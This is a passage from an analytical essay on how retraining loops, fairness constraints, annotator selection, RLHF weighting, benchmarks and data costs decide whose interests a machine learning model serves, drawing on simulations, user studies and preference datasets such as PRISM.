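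Accent B's numbers stay above 100 because newcomers arrive at a fixed rate, which would not hold if people joined by word of mouth. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a simulated recommender system that replaces each departing user with a newcomer, who is more likely to come from whichever group is larger at the time. This imitates people joining where others like them already are. The two groups began with 496 and 504 users, and one of them ended with 8.9 percent of the total.

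Retraining can add less error for a group that is already small. If accent B supplies 10 percent of both the initial users and the arrivals, the first model gives it a risk of 3.24. About 4 percent of its speakers stay, compared with 96 percent for accent A, and its share drops to 5.6 percent in one round. But its risk can never exceed 4, which is its risk when the model is at accent A's best setting. Most of the harm to this group therefore comes from the first training run, and retraining matters more for groups that start with nearly equal shares.

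Finally, the model assumes that the developer trains only on recordings from current users. If the developer kept every recording ever collected, each group's share of the data would change more slowly. If the developer bought recordings from a data company, or an employer required everybody to use the product, a group's error would no longer affect its share.

### The 2018 simulation and the autocomplete study

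Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the retraining loop with a binary classifier and two equally large groups whose points had different distributions. One boundary worked well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone classified only half of the other group's points correctly. Each round, 1,000 new users joined each group, and users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate.

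ERM began with high and nearly equal accuracy for both groups. Random fluctuations then gave one group slightly fewer examples, and on most runs that group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. With DRO, which trains against the worst reweighting of the data, the group's accuracy stayed around 80 percent. Even when a group was reduced to 1 percent of the data, its accuracy under DRO stayed at 75 percent. With weekly retraining, 300 rounds would take almost six years, and few developers would leave the rest of the system unchanged for that long.

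Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that if DRO keeps the worst-case risk low enough in every round, no group's share falls below a chosen minimum. For example, suppose two groups supply equal numbers of newcomers, no group ever keeps more than 90 percent of its users, and the developer wants both shares to stay above 20 percent. Keeping at least 75 percent of each group's users every round is then enough. Checking this condition requires knowing the arrival rates and the retention function, which they acknowledge makes it hard to verify in practice.

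Their second study, which involved people, used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted by estimated demographic group into African-American English and Standard American English. The team built five training mixtures, in which African-American English made up 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 percent, and trained two autocomplete systems on each, one with ERM and one with DRO. All ten systems were bigram models, which suggest the next word from the current word alone.

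The team recruited paid online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant used a mouse and an on-screen keyboard to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects while one of the ten systems offered suggestions. Fifty people tested each combination of system and dialect, for a total of 1,000. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. The team treated the fraction who said yes as the retention rate.

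They then fitted curves through the five mixtures to estimate satisfaction and retention at any data share, and ran the update equations on those curves. DRO raised the minority dialect's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while the majority dialect did slightly worse.

These figures are weak evidence about users leaving a service, because nobody in the study had a service to leave. A participant who said no after a ten-minute task was answering a hypothetical question, and people's actual habits also depend on the alternatives available to them. Participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, so someone who found a tweet's spelling unfamiliar might blame the suggestions. The satisfaction score measured how happy they were with the paid task as a whole. With 50 people per combination, a single retention rate could easily be off by 6 points.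 The loop took place only in the calculation, and no model in the study learned from participants who had stayed. The team explains that a fully online experiment would have been too expensive.

The study gives some support to one link in the chain. The training objective affected how willing people said they were to keep using the system, and the effect was larger for the dialect that ERM had served worse.

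### Fairness rules in the loop

Imposing a fairness rule on each model to counter the loop can make matters worse, as Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*. Their decision maker accepts people from two groups if their scores pass a threshold, and may set a different threshold for each group. User numbers follow the same equation as in the 2018 model.

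With separate thresholds and no fairness rule, the groups do not conflict, since each can have the threshold with the fewest errors. Several common rules tie the thresholds together. Statistical parity requires the same acceptance rate in both groups, and one version of equal opportunity requires the same false positive rate, the fraction of people who should have been rejected but were accepted. Under either rule, or under a single shared threshold, moving closer to the best threshold for one group means moving away from the best threshold for the other. The decision maker still minimizes the total number of errors, so the larger group gets the better compromise. Zhang and colleagues prove that once the ratio of group sizes begins to move, it keeps moving in the same direction. If the score distributions stay fixed, the ratio approaches

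(b_1/b_2) · (1 − ν_2)/(1 − ν_1)

where ν_1 and ν_2 are the final retention rates. With equal arrivals and retention rates of 90 and 80 percent, the first group ends up twice as large as the second, and with 99 and 80 percent it ends up twenty times as large. Small differences in retention therefore matter most when nearly everybody stays.

A rule that equalizes the two groups' loss avoids this if loss makes people leave, because both groups then have the same retention rate and the ratio stays at b_1/b_2. In simulations, only this rule, of the four tested, preserved the groups' representation. Under the other three, one group came to dominate even when more newcomers came from the other group. But loan applicants may leave because the lender turned them down, whether or not the decision was correct, and equal error rates would not equalize their departures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that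 a developer has to understand why users leave before choosing a fairness rule, and they give a method for finding a suitable rule once the causes are known.

They assumed those causes rather than measuring them. Even their test on census records used an invented retention rule, because the records contain no departures. Several later studies make similar assumptions. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) assumes that the probability of taking part is proportional to how well the model performs for that person. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) assumes that users are less likely to leave as recommendation quality rises. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) lets each group's share depend on its loss and finds that a fairness mechanism narrows the gap in simulation. These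 studies work out what would happen if errors drove people away, so their agreement is not evidence that errors do.

Creager and colleagues suggest a way to keep such assumptions visible. They redraw the 2018 model as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities determine which others. An analyst can then replace one mechanism, such as the link from a group's risk to its size in the next round, and keep the rest. Creager and colleagues propose changing how groups enter and leave, or changing the groups' distributions, but they run no experiments on this model. Only data on users can show whether the arrows are right.

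### Evidence about real departures

The most relevant usage data come from music streaming. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 410 million interactions between listeners and items on a commercial platform. It sorted listeners by how much of their activity involved popular items, and counted anyone inactive for 30 consecutive days as having left. Nearly half of the listeners with mostly niche tastes left, compared with a quarter of those with mostly popular tastes.

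Disparity amplification would predict this large difference in actual behavior, but the difference does not show that poor recommendations caused the departures. Listeners with niche tastes may subscribe to several services, or the platform may lack the music they want. Shashidhar and colleagues also found that listeners who left had tended to click on items lower in the list. This is consistent with the ranking serving them badly, but it is still a correlation.

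They simulated the retraining loop. In their model, a recommender guesses from a listener's features whether she prefers popular or niche items. Listeners of her type become more likely to return after a correct guess and less likely to return after a wrong one. The recommender adapts much faster than the listeners. They prove that the two groups never both disappear, that the niche group disappears when the popular group's share exceeds a threshold, and that both groups stay if their features are different enough. The last result matches the case of the driver whose prompt names the country.

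The threshold can be low. In one synthetic example it was 0.35, so the niche group vanished even though the two groups were equally large, because its members were harder to classify. The threshold also moves as listeners come and go. In another example the service first gained listeners of both kinds, then began to lose the niche ones. When the team fitted the model to the platform's data and ran it for 100,000 steps, the niche group left. This simulation shows that the platform's data satisfy the conditions under which the model predicts departure. The team goes too far in calling it concrete evidence that the model captures bias in real systems, because nobody observed the platform's recommendations getting worse for niche listeners as those listeners left.

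*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports an experiment on a job-matching platform in which the operators adjusted recommendations to keep users from leaving, especially users who had received little exposure. The treated group had lower estimated odds of leaving and an estimated 5.4 percent more matches, but neither difference was statistically conclusive. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor rules out a useful effect of better service on retention, and it did not follow the platform through repeated retraining.

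For speech recognition, the evidence is self-reported. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. Of these, 83 percent said they repeat themselves when a recognizer fails, and 50 percent said they stop using the technology. The share who said they stop ranged from 36 percent on the Gulf Coast to 80 percent among the 25 participants in Tucson.

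All the participants said they regularly used voice technology, so people who had quit for good would have been unlikely to qualify. Many of those who "stop" probably give up on a task and come back later. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers. Of the participants, 76 percent were willing to contribute voice samples to improve recognition of their dialect, and another 18 percent answered maybe, which goes against the 2018 model's assumption that badly served people stop supplying data. A developer who asked for recordings could therefore weaken the loop considerably.

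Liang and Wassink also found that 58 percent of participants in Atlanta said they change the way they speak when the recognizer fails, and 71 percent at the other three sites said they slow down. If a service trains on such recordings, speakers of a dialect can keep their full share of the data while the recognizer learns little about how they normally talk.

Measuring disparity amplification in the field would require tracking, over several rounds of retraining, which groups' users left, how each group's share of the training data changed, and how well each retrained model performed for each group. No published study appears to have done all three for a deployed product. Each step in the process is plausible, and the streaming data support one of them, but it is still a prediction that real groups lose accuracy this way.

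### Users who can choose another model

In the 2018 model, users have only one service to choose from, so leaving it is a loss to them. If there were two recognizers, the departures that ruin a single shared model could instead give everyone a good one. Speakers of accent A might drift to one recognizer and speakers of accent B to the other. Each company would then retrain on its own customers, and the settings would move to −1 and +1, where every speaker has a risk of 0.

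*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) extends the retention model to several competing systems. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) proves that training each model on the users who choose it can make the models overspecialized, and studies how well they work for people outside their existing customer base. For example, a speaker of accent B who has to use the other company's recognizer at work would be worse off than with a shared compromise model. The paper proposes that each developer query its competitors' models to learn about the users it does not see.

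### Loops in which nobody leaves

A chatbot developer can collect preference data from the product's own users, such as whether they copy an answer. The central difficulty in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) is that a missing signal does not mean dislike. People who ask factual questions often copy a good answer into a document, whereas people in open conversation rarely copy anything, even when they are pleased. If groups use the product for different purposes, their shares of the feedback can differ even if they are equally large and loyal. The reward model would then learn mostly from the group whose habits produce the clearest signals, and retraining on such data could widen the gap in error between groups even if no users leave.

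Training on a model's own outputs creates a stronger loop. Suppose a chatbot gives answer X to half of its users and answer Y to the other half. For the next round, the developer shows each user two answers drawn from the chatbot, keeps the one the user prefers and retrains on what was kept. If 55 percent of users prefer X, the share q of X in the chatbot's answers changes by

q(1 − q)(2 · 0.55 − 1) = 0.1 · q(1 − q)

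per round. It rises from 50 to 52.5 percent after one round, reaches 90 percent after about 22 rounds and continues toward 100. All the users stay, and their preferences never change. Fitting a single reward model to everybody's comparisons, without any further optimization, would have given X odds of 55 to 45. The loop turns a narrow majority into unanimity because each round applies the majority's preference again to data that already reflects it.

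Several theoretical studies analyze such loops. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' tastes shift toward what the model shows them. When training relies entirely on outputs that users have selected, the output with an initial advantage eventually dominates, so the result can depend on where the model started as well as on what people originally wanted. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025) consider a model whose owner filters its outputs before the public selects among them. They prove that no such repeated selection under the Bradley–Terry model can preserve diversity, ensure symmetric influence and remove dependence on the starting point all at once. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) warns that the people who select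 the data may lack diversity, citing an image dataset whose raters came mostly from Western, educated and wealthy populations.

Wei and colleagues study mixing in reference data from outside the loop as a remedy. In the chatbot example, suppose that people write 10 percent of each round's training answers, and that 55 percent of those are X. The share of X then settles at about 73 percent instead of rising to 100. A little outside data keeps Y from disappearing, although the majority's answer remains over-represented. Wei and colleagues choose the reference data and their proportion together to steer the model toward a desired outcome at the lowest collection cost, so the developer has to decide what outcome to aim for.

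## Whether choosing a data mixture is choosing whose interests count

A developer who adds reference data to steer a model toward a chosen outcome knows she is deciding something for other people. Most developers choose data for ordinary reasons, such as quality and price. People who say that these developers are still choosing whose interests count may mean any of three things.

People who say that choosing a data mixture is choosing whose interests count may mean that a different mixture would give some people a better model and others a worse one. Researchers can test this by training or selecting models on different mixtures and measuring the results for each group. The mixture has no such effect when a model fits every group well regardless of how the groups are weighted.

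People who say that choosing a data mixture is choosing whose interests count may mean that the trained model is the one a planner with particular welfare weights would have chosen. Finding those weights requires a calculation and an assumption about welfare. In the two-accent example, changing that assumption moved the implied weights from 9:1 to 729:1.

People who say that choosing a data mixture is choosing whose interests count may mean that whoever chose the mixture is responsible for it and owes the people it affects a justification. Whether that is true depends on who had control, what alternatives they had and what they could have foreseen. It also depends on a moral premise about when control over others calls for a justification, so measurements alone can't settle it.

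A developer may be responsible for a model that works worse for one group without having traded that group's interests against another's. For example, if a supplier delivers bad transcripts for accent B only, speakers of accent B get a worse speech recognizer and nobody gains much.

### Comparisons, people and affected people

A group's data share depends on how many people belong to it and on how much data each of them supplies. If γ_k is the group's population share and m_k is the average number of examples per member, then

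α_k = γ_k m_k / Σ_j γ_j m_j

Suppose 1,000 people compare chatbot responses. A tenth of them make 90 comparisons each and the other 900 make 10 each, so each group supplies 9,000 comparisons. The heavy contributors have a population share of 10 percent and a data share of 50 percent. Suppose also that 80 percent of the heavy contributors and 40 percent of the others prefer response A to response B, and that each person always gives the same answer when comparing the two.

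Pooled fitting gives each comparison one vote. A wins 60 percent of the votes, and its score ends up about 0.41 above B's. If the developer divides each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its author wrote, each person gets one vote instead. A then wins 44 percent, and its score ends up about 0.24 below B's, so changing only the weights changes which response is preferred.

Both rules leave out people who supply no comparisons. Some of them use the model without rating it, and others never use it, such as people who receive emails it wrote or job applicants whose letters an employer summarizes with it. Suppose the 1,000 annotators are typical of half the affected people, and the other half supply no comparisons.

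| Counting rule | Weight of the heavy contributors | Support for A |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per comparison | 50% | 60% |
| One vote per person who compared | 10% | 44% |
| One vote per affected person | 5% | between 22% and 72% |

The last range is wide because the silent half might all prefer B or all prefer A. Importance weighting cannot narrow it, because a group without data has α_k = 0, which makes the factor λ_k/α_k undefined. The developer has to ask these people what they prefer or assume that their preferences resemble somebody else's.

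Giving each comparison one vote can reasonably be defended when the comparisons come from ordinary use. If the heavy contributors also make half of all requests, the 60 percent estimates the share of answers that will please the person who asked. This defense fails for paid annotators, because the number of comparisons they contribute depends on how many tasks they accept, not on how much they use the model.

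Many comparisons from one person also provide less evidence than the same number from different people. If a person always answers a question the same way, 90 of her answers to it contain no more information than one. The per-comparison average in the example is then only as precise as an average over 360 people, although 1,000 took part. A developer who regards comparisons purely as evidence therefore also has a reason to limit how much each person counts.

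Statistical needs can also exclude people. To estimate each person's preferences separately, Wojtowicz and colleagues needed many answers from each person. From millions of participants in the Moral Machine, they kept only those with between 100 and 500 responses. From a dataset of chatbot comparisons by more than 3,000 people, they kept the 2,387 with at least 20. Their method treats those people as individuals, but it doesn't count the preferences of people who answered too few questions.

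### Choosing the raters

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct test of how the choice of raters affects other people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, received up to four responses from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which was recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The team asked everyone for six conversations, which kept the amount of data per person nearly equal.

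The experiment used two groups of roughly 300 participants each, one matched to the British census and the other to the American one by age, ethnicity and gender. In each trial, a panel of raters drawn from one of these groups picked the model with the highest average rating among its members. The team then imposed that model on everyone and measured their welfare. It compared seven ways of drawing the panel:

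- 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the census-matched group;
- 100 men;
- 100 white people;
- 100 people aged 45 or over.

The team measured welfare as the average rating of the chosen model and as the probability that a person would rate its response highest among those shown. They calculated both for the whole group and separately for participants who were not male, not white or under 45.

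Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model with low average welfare. A panel of 100 men did worse for the American population than a representative panel of 100. More surprisingly, the choices of 100 white raters gave the American population as a whole higher welfare than those of a representative panel, but left non-white participants worse off. This is probably because white participants were the majority, so polling only them gave a less noisy estimate of the majority's favorite model. A developer who judged panels by average welfare would therefore prefer the all-white panel.

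This is good evidence of distributive effects, with some limits. The panels chose among finished models, and training on their preferences could distribute the effects differently. The raters also came from the same groups of 300 whose welfare the team measured, which favors large representative panels because they include many of those people. Finally, the ratings covered only responses that the models were told to keep to 50 words or fewer.

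No model satisfied most people. The one most popular with Americans had only a 45 percent chance of being rated highest when a participant saw it beside three others picked at random, compared with 25 percent by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model can be expected to satisfy everybody's preferences.

The topics that raters talk about also affect the ranking. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects and lower when participants could discuss anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Mistral-7b, another small model, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall. Some of these shifts may be noise. When the team repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the scores for the group's collective preference were spread fairly evenly among the top ten models.

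PRISM shows how a sample size chosen for statistical reasons can also affect how much a group's preferences count. Kirk and colleagues wanted about 300 people in each census-matched group because the recruitment platform guaranteed representativeness only at that size. British participants therefore make up about a fifth of the dataset, although Britain has less than 1 percent of the world's population. The team acknowledges the bias toward two Western countries. Nobody meant this share as a judgment about how much British preferences matter, but a developer who fitted one reward model to the pooled ratings would give them about a fifth of the weight.

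### What one more comparison does to everyone else

Wojtowicz and colleagues relate a person's data share more precisely to other people's welfare. They assume each person's utility is a weighted sum of features of the response. The trained model picks between two responses with the probability that the fitted scores predict, and a person's welfare is the utility they gain compared with a choice made by coin flip.

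If the prompts in training resemble the prompts after release, pooled RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws an annotator with probability equal to their share of the comparisons on that question, and follows that annotator's choice. In the example with 18,000 comparisons, the heavy contributors would decide half of the questions. The mixture therefore embodies a weighting in a clear sense, since an annotator's share of the data is also their share of the decisions. This equivalence depends on the model choosing at random with the fitted probabilities. If training pushes the model to give the top-scoring response every time, a narrow majority of the votes can decide every question.

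The paper then asks what happens when the developer shifts a little training weight to one comparison. The effect on average welfare, per unit of weight, is

[σ(d) − σ(g)] · S

where d is how much the annotator prefers the first response to the second, and g is the gap between their fitted scores. The bracket is the difference between her probability of choosing the first response and the model's. A comparison from someone who already agrees with the model has no effect. S is the change in average welfare from pushing the fitted scores toward the first response. It is the same whoever made the comparison, and it covers every prompt that the push affects, because prompts share features. The people in the average can include those who supplied no data, provided that somebody knows their utilities.

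In the population where 60 percent prefer A by 2 units and 40 percent prefer B by 4, pooled fitting makes the model choose A with probability 0.536. With only one pair of responses, S is the average utility gap, −0.4.

| Source of the extra comparison | Difference from the model's probability | Effect on average welfare | Share of comparisons | Effect times share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who prefers A | +0.345 | −0.138 | 0.6 | −0.083 |
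| Someone who prefers B | −0.518 | +0.207 | 0.4 | +0.083 |

Shifting one percentage point of training weight to a person who prefers B lowers the welfare of everyone who prefers A by about 0.010 and raises the welfare of everyone who prefers B by about 0.021. Average welfare rises by 0.002. Shifting that weight to a person who prefers A lowers average welfare.

The effects in the last column cancel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that they always cancel at the RLHF solution, whereas a weighting that maximizes welfare makes the effect zero for each comparison it uses. They present this contrast as the main result of this part of their analysis, but we learn little about RLHF in particular from the cancellation. Increasing the weight of every comparison in proportion to its current share is like adding a second copy of the dataset, which leaves the trained model unchanged. The average effect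 must therefore be zero for any method that depends only on the proportions of the data, including one that uses the best possible weighting.

The condition on each comparison is the informative one. In this example, it implies that adding weight to people who prefer B keeps raising average welfare until they supply all the comparisons. The model then chooses A only 1.8 percent of the time, and average welfare rises from −0.014, slightly worse than a coin flip, to 0.193. The planner discards everyone else's comparisons because the logistic curve understates how strongly people who prefer B feel. She still counts everybody equally, so the people whose comparisons she discards keep their full 60 percent of the welfare weight.

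A less drastic correction is to raise the share of comparisons supplied by people who prefer B from 40 to about 56 percent, which makes the fitted score gap equal the average utility gap of −0.4. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that weights which depend on who made each comparison can recover any weighted average of people's preferences. However, the developer must know those preferences.

### Tests on real choices

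Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their framework to four sets of human choices. In the first, respondents decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity chose between possible recipients of donations. The third consisted of Moral Machine answers, and the fourth, Community Alignment, of comparisons of language-model responses by people in five countries. The team estimated each person's preferences from their answers and calculated the welfare that different models would produce.

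The table covers the lottery in which each person has the same chance of deciding. Pooled RLHF approaches this lottery when everyone supplies an equal share of the comparisons and chooses consistently. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 0.60 means a split of 80 to 20. Lost welfare is how far average welfare falls below its highest possible value. The last column gives the correlation between two estimates of how one person's participation affects each other person's welfare. The team made these estimates from two random halves of everyone's answers.

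| Dataset | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Correlation between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 0.90 |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% | 0.39 |
| Food charity | 0.52 | 31.0% | 0.46 |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% | 0.08 |

The lottery loses more welfare when people are more evenly divided. In Community Alignment, pooled RLHF, the lottery and the model with the highest average welfare each left some annotators worse off than a coin flip would have. The choice of weights therefore matters for real preferences over chatbot answers, at least if the estimated utilities are right.

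The low correlations make it hard to say whose data helps or harms whom. The two estimates nearly agree for kidney allocation, where each person answered hundreds of questions. They agree only loosely for Community Alignment, with about 57 answers per person, and hardly at all for the Moral Machine. These tests also measure the spread of welfare and the effect of leaving people out, so they do not directly test the theorem about marginal effects.

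The team also tried setting a floor under each person's welfare, which acts like extra weight for the people it protects. In Community Alignment, the floor removed the worst outcomes but somewhat lowered the average, and protecting a small number of people caused the drop. A developer who sets no weights and only promises that nobody will do worse than with a coin flip has therefore still given some people more weight than others.

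These calculations count only the welfare of the people who answered the questions. In the kidney data, patients' interests matter only to the extent that respondents care about them. Giving each respondent one vote on who gets an organ is very different from giving one to each person affected.

### What annotators are there to do

Whether a developer should count comparisons, annotators or affected people depends on why she asks annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they may hold some authority to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public.

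The roles have different implications for the choice of annotators. The last column of the table applies them to the 100 heavy contributors above.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Use of a representative sample | The heavy contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | None | Keep all their comparisons if they agree with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge, from varied situations | Variety matters more than proportions | Keep all their comparisons if they are accurate |
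| Evidence about a community's views | A proportional sample, or good judges of local opinion | It gives an accurate poll | Reduce their weight to 10 percent |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | It gives the annotators their standing to decide | Give each person one vote |

If the annotators only extend the designers' judgments, they don't need to represent the public, although one can still object to the designers having that much control. If they provide evidence about harm, a small group may deserve far more annotators than its share of the population, because people in different situations may notice harms that others overlook. A departure from population shares needs correcting only if the annotators provide evidence about a community's views or hold authority.

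Authority is the most demanding role. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no right to decide for others, but that a group can acquire one if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Such a group would be a kind of "mini-legislature". Crowdworkers who signed up for paid tasks do not meet this standard, and even PRISM's census-matched groups fall short of a random draw from the public. People outside the developer's country, and people who are affected by the model but never use it, can also ask why the legislature should represent others and not them.

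Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of question. A developer may reasonably decide the chatbot's tone herself. Judging the accuracy of a medication dose requires evidence about facts, and judging offensiveness requires evidence about a community's standards. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance or decline to answer, he favors binding public input. Coyne leaves open how to combine the results into one model, and grants that weighting the different kinds of question raises the same problem again.

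### What developers have said about their annotators

Developers' own descriptions show which of these roles they had in mind, and Coyne collects several from the papers that established RLHF between 2019 and 2022. The clearest is in the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, where OpenAI's researchers write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. This is the extension role, which gives a minority's views no claim to a particular share.

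Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a different approach in the same year. Its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement. Coyne classifies this as evidence. The researchers' stated reason concerned quality and cost. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give a return on investment comparable to that of a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. The paper mentions a fairer process mainly as a possibility, suggesting that more of society's stakeholders could have a say in how developers create and select such data.

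Some research proposals are explicitly motivated by fairness, and Coyne cites two. *Jury learning* (2022) lets a practitioner choose which groups' judgments determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions. A 2024 method gives priority to the groups with the worst cumulative loss. Both make the choice of weights visible, but as proposals they aren't evidence of what companies do with their products.

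The company papers are also old by the standards of the field. They show how the developers reasoned when they introduced the technique, but not which mixtures were used to train the models on sale in 2026. A useful disclosure would give the number of annotators and comparisons from each source, the weight of each source in training, and the reason for that weight. From the number of annotators alone, a reader could not tell the 10 percent population share from the 50 percent data share in the example above.

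Coyne warns that a company might advertise that representative annotators decided how its model behaves, even though it had removed annotators who disagreed with its staff. The annotators would then seem to share responsibility for harmful outputs, although the company had kept control. A claim that a sample was diverse or representative is therefore weak evidence of shared control unless the company also says how it selected, instructed and overruled its annotators.

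### Mixtures tuned for scores and cost

A developer may reply that she never weighs anyone's interests. She tries different mixtures, keeps the one with the best benchmark score and stops buying data when it gets too expensive. Many mixtures plausibly come about this way, and her reply answers an accusation of favoritism well.

Choosing the mixture by benchmark loss does not remove the weighting if the benchmark contains people who disagree, because the weights then come from the benchmark's composition instead of the data shares. In the two-accent example, suppose 20 percent of the benchmark recordings come from accent B. The developer searches over mixtures without knowing that accents exist and finds that benchmark loss is lowest when accent B supplies 20 percent of the training data. This puts θ at −0.6, with a risk of 0.16 for accent A and 2.56 for accent B. If the benchmark contained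 no accent B recordings, she would drop that accent from the training data, and its risk would rise to 4.

The reply is partly right, because the training mixture may not reflect the developer's values. In realistic models, the best training share need not equal the benchmark share, so a tuned mixture may only be an efficient way to lower the benchmark loss. The benchmark sets the weights on different groups' interests, though fewer people look for them there.

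Prices can act as weights too. Suppose the benchmark has equal numbers of recordings from both accents, so that a half-and-half training set would be best, but accent B's recordings cost more. Say that raising accent B's share by 10 percentage points costs as much as the developer would pay to lower the average benchmark loss by 0.1. She then sets accent B's share at 37.5 percent, which gives accent A a risk of 0.56 and accent B a risk of 1.56, whereas an even split would have given both a risk of 1. A planner who faced no costs and gave the accents welfare weights of 0.625 and 0.375 would choose the same model. The developer need not be biased against either group, since she would have treated accent A the same way if its recordings had cost more, but the model still serves speakers of accent B worse because of the price.

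The cheapest sample can be quite lopsided. Kirk and colleagues found that, outside Britain and the United States, the workers on their recruitment platform were concentrated in Europe and North America, so they had to set up 33 separate studies for individual countries to balance the regions. A developer who took the first available workers would have given those regions most of the weight that didn't go to Britain and the United States.

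PRISM also provides evidence that benchmarks differ in the way the reply does not account for. Kirk and colleagues used the same method to rank models on PRISM data and on votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse on PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr-7b did significantly better. A developer choosing among those models would have picked differently depending on the benchmark. The two datasets differ in topics as well as raters, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the difference in raters.

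A developer could check whether her tuning hides a weighting by changing the groups' shares of the benchmark, tuning the mixture again and seeing whether any group's risk changes. For school mathematics, where a correct answer is correct for everyone, the risks may well stay the same. For preference data, some group's risk will usually change, unless the model knows enough about each user to serve the groups differently. The test requires group labels on the benchmark, which is less work than labeling the whole training set.

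Whether the developer is answerable for the outcome is harder to settle. When she tunes for a benchmark, the outcome is still within her control, because she chose the benchmark and decided how much to spend. She may not have foreseen the effect on a small group, but she could have measured it. Wojtowicz and colleagues similarly argue that explicit weights concentrate power in whoever sets them, but that pooled RLHF already fixes weights through the choice of annotators. They leave open who should set the weights.

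Still, some developers may not owe everyone a justification. A shoe manufacturer also decides whose feet to fit, and people with unusual feet rarely think it has wronged them by following demand. Coyne also allows that companies have a legitimate interest in how their own models talk. The case for a justification is stronger when the stakes are high and people have no alternative, as when a hospital takes its notes with a single speech recognizer. A patient whose accent it mishears did not choose the product and may have no way to avoid it.
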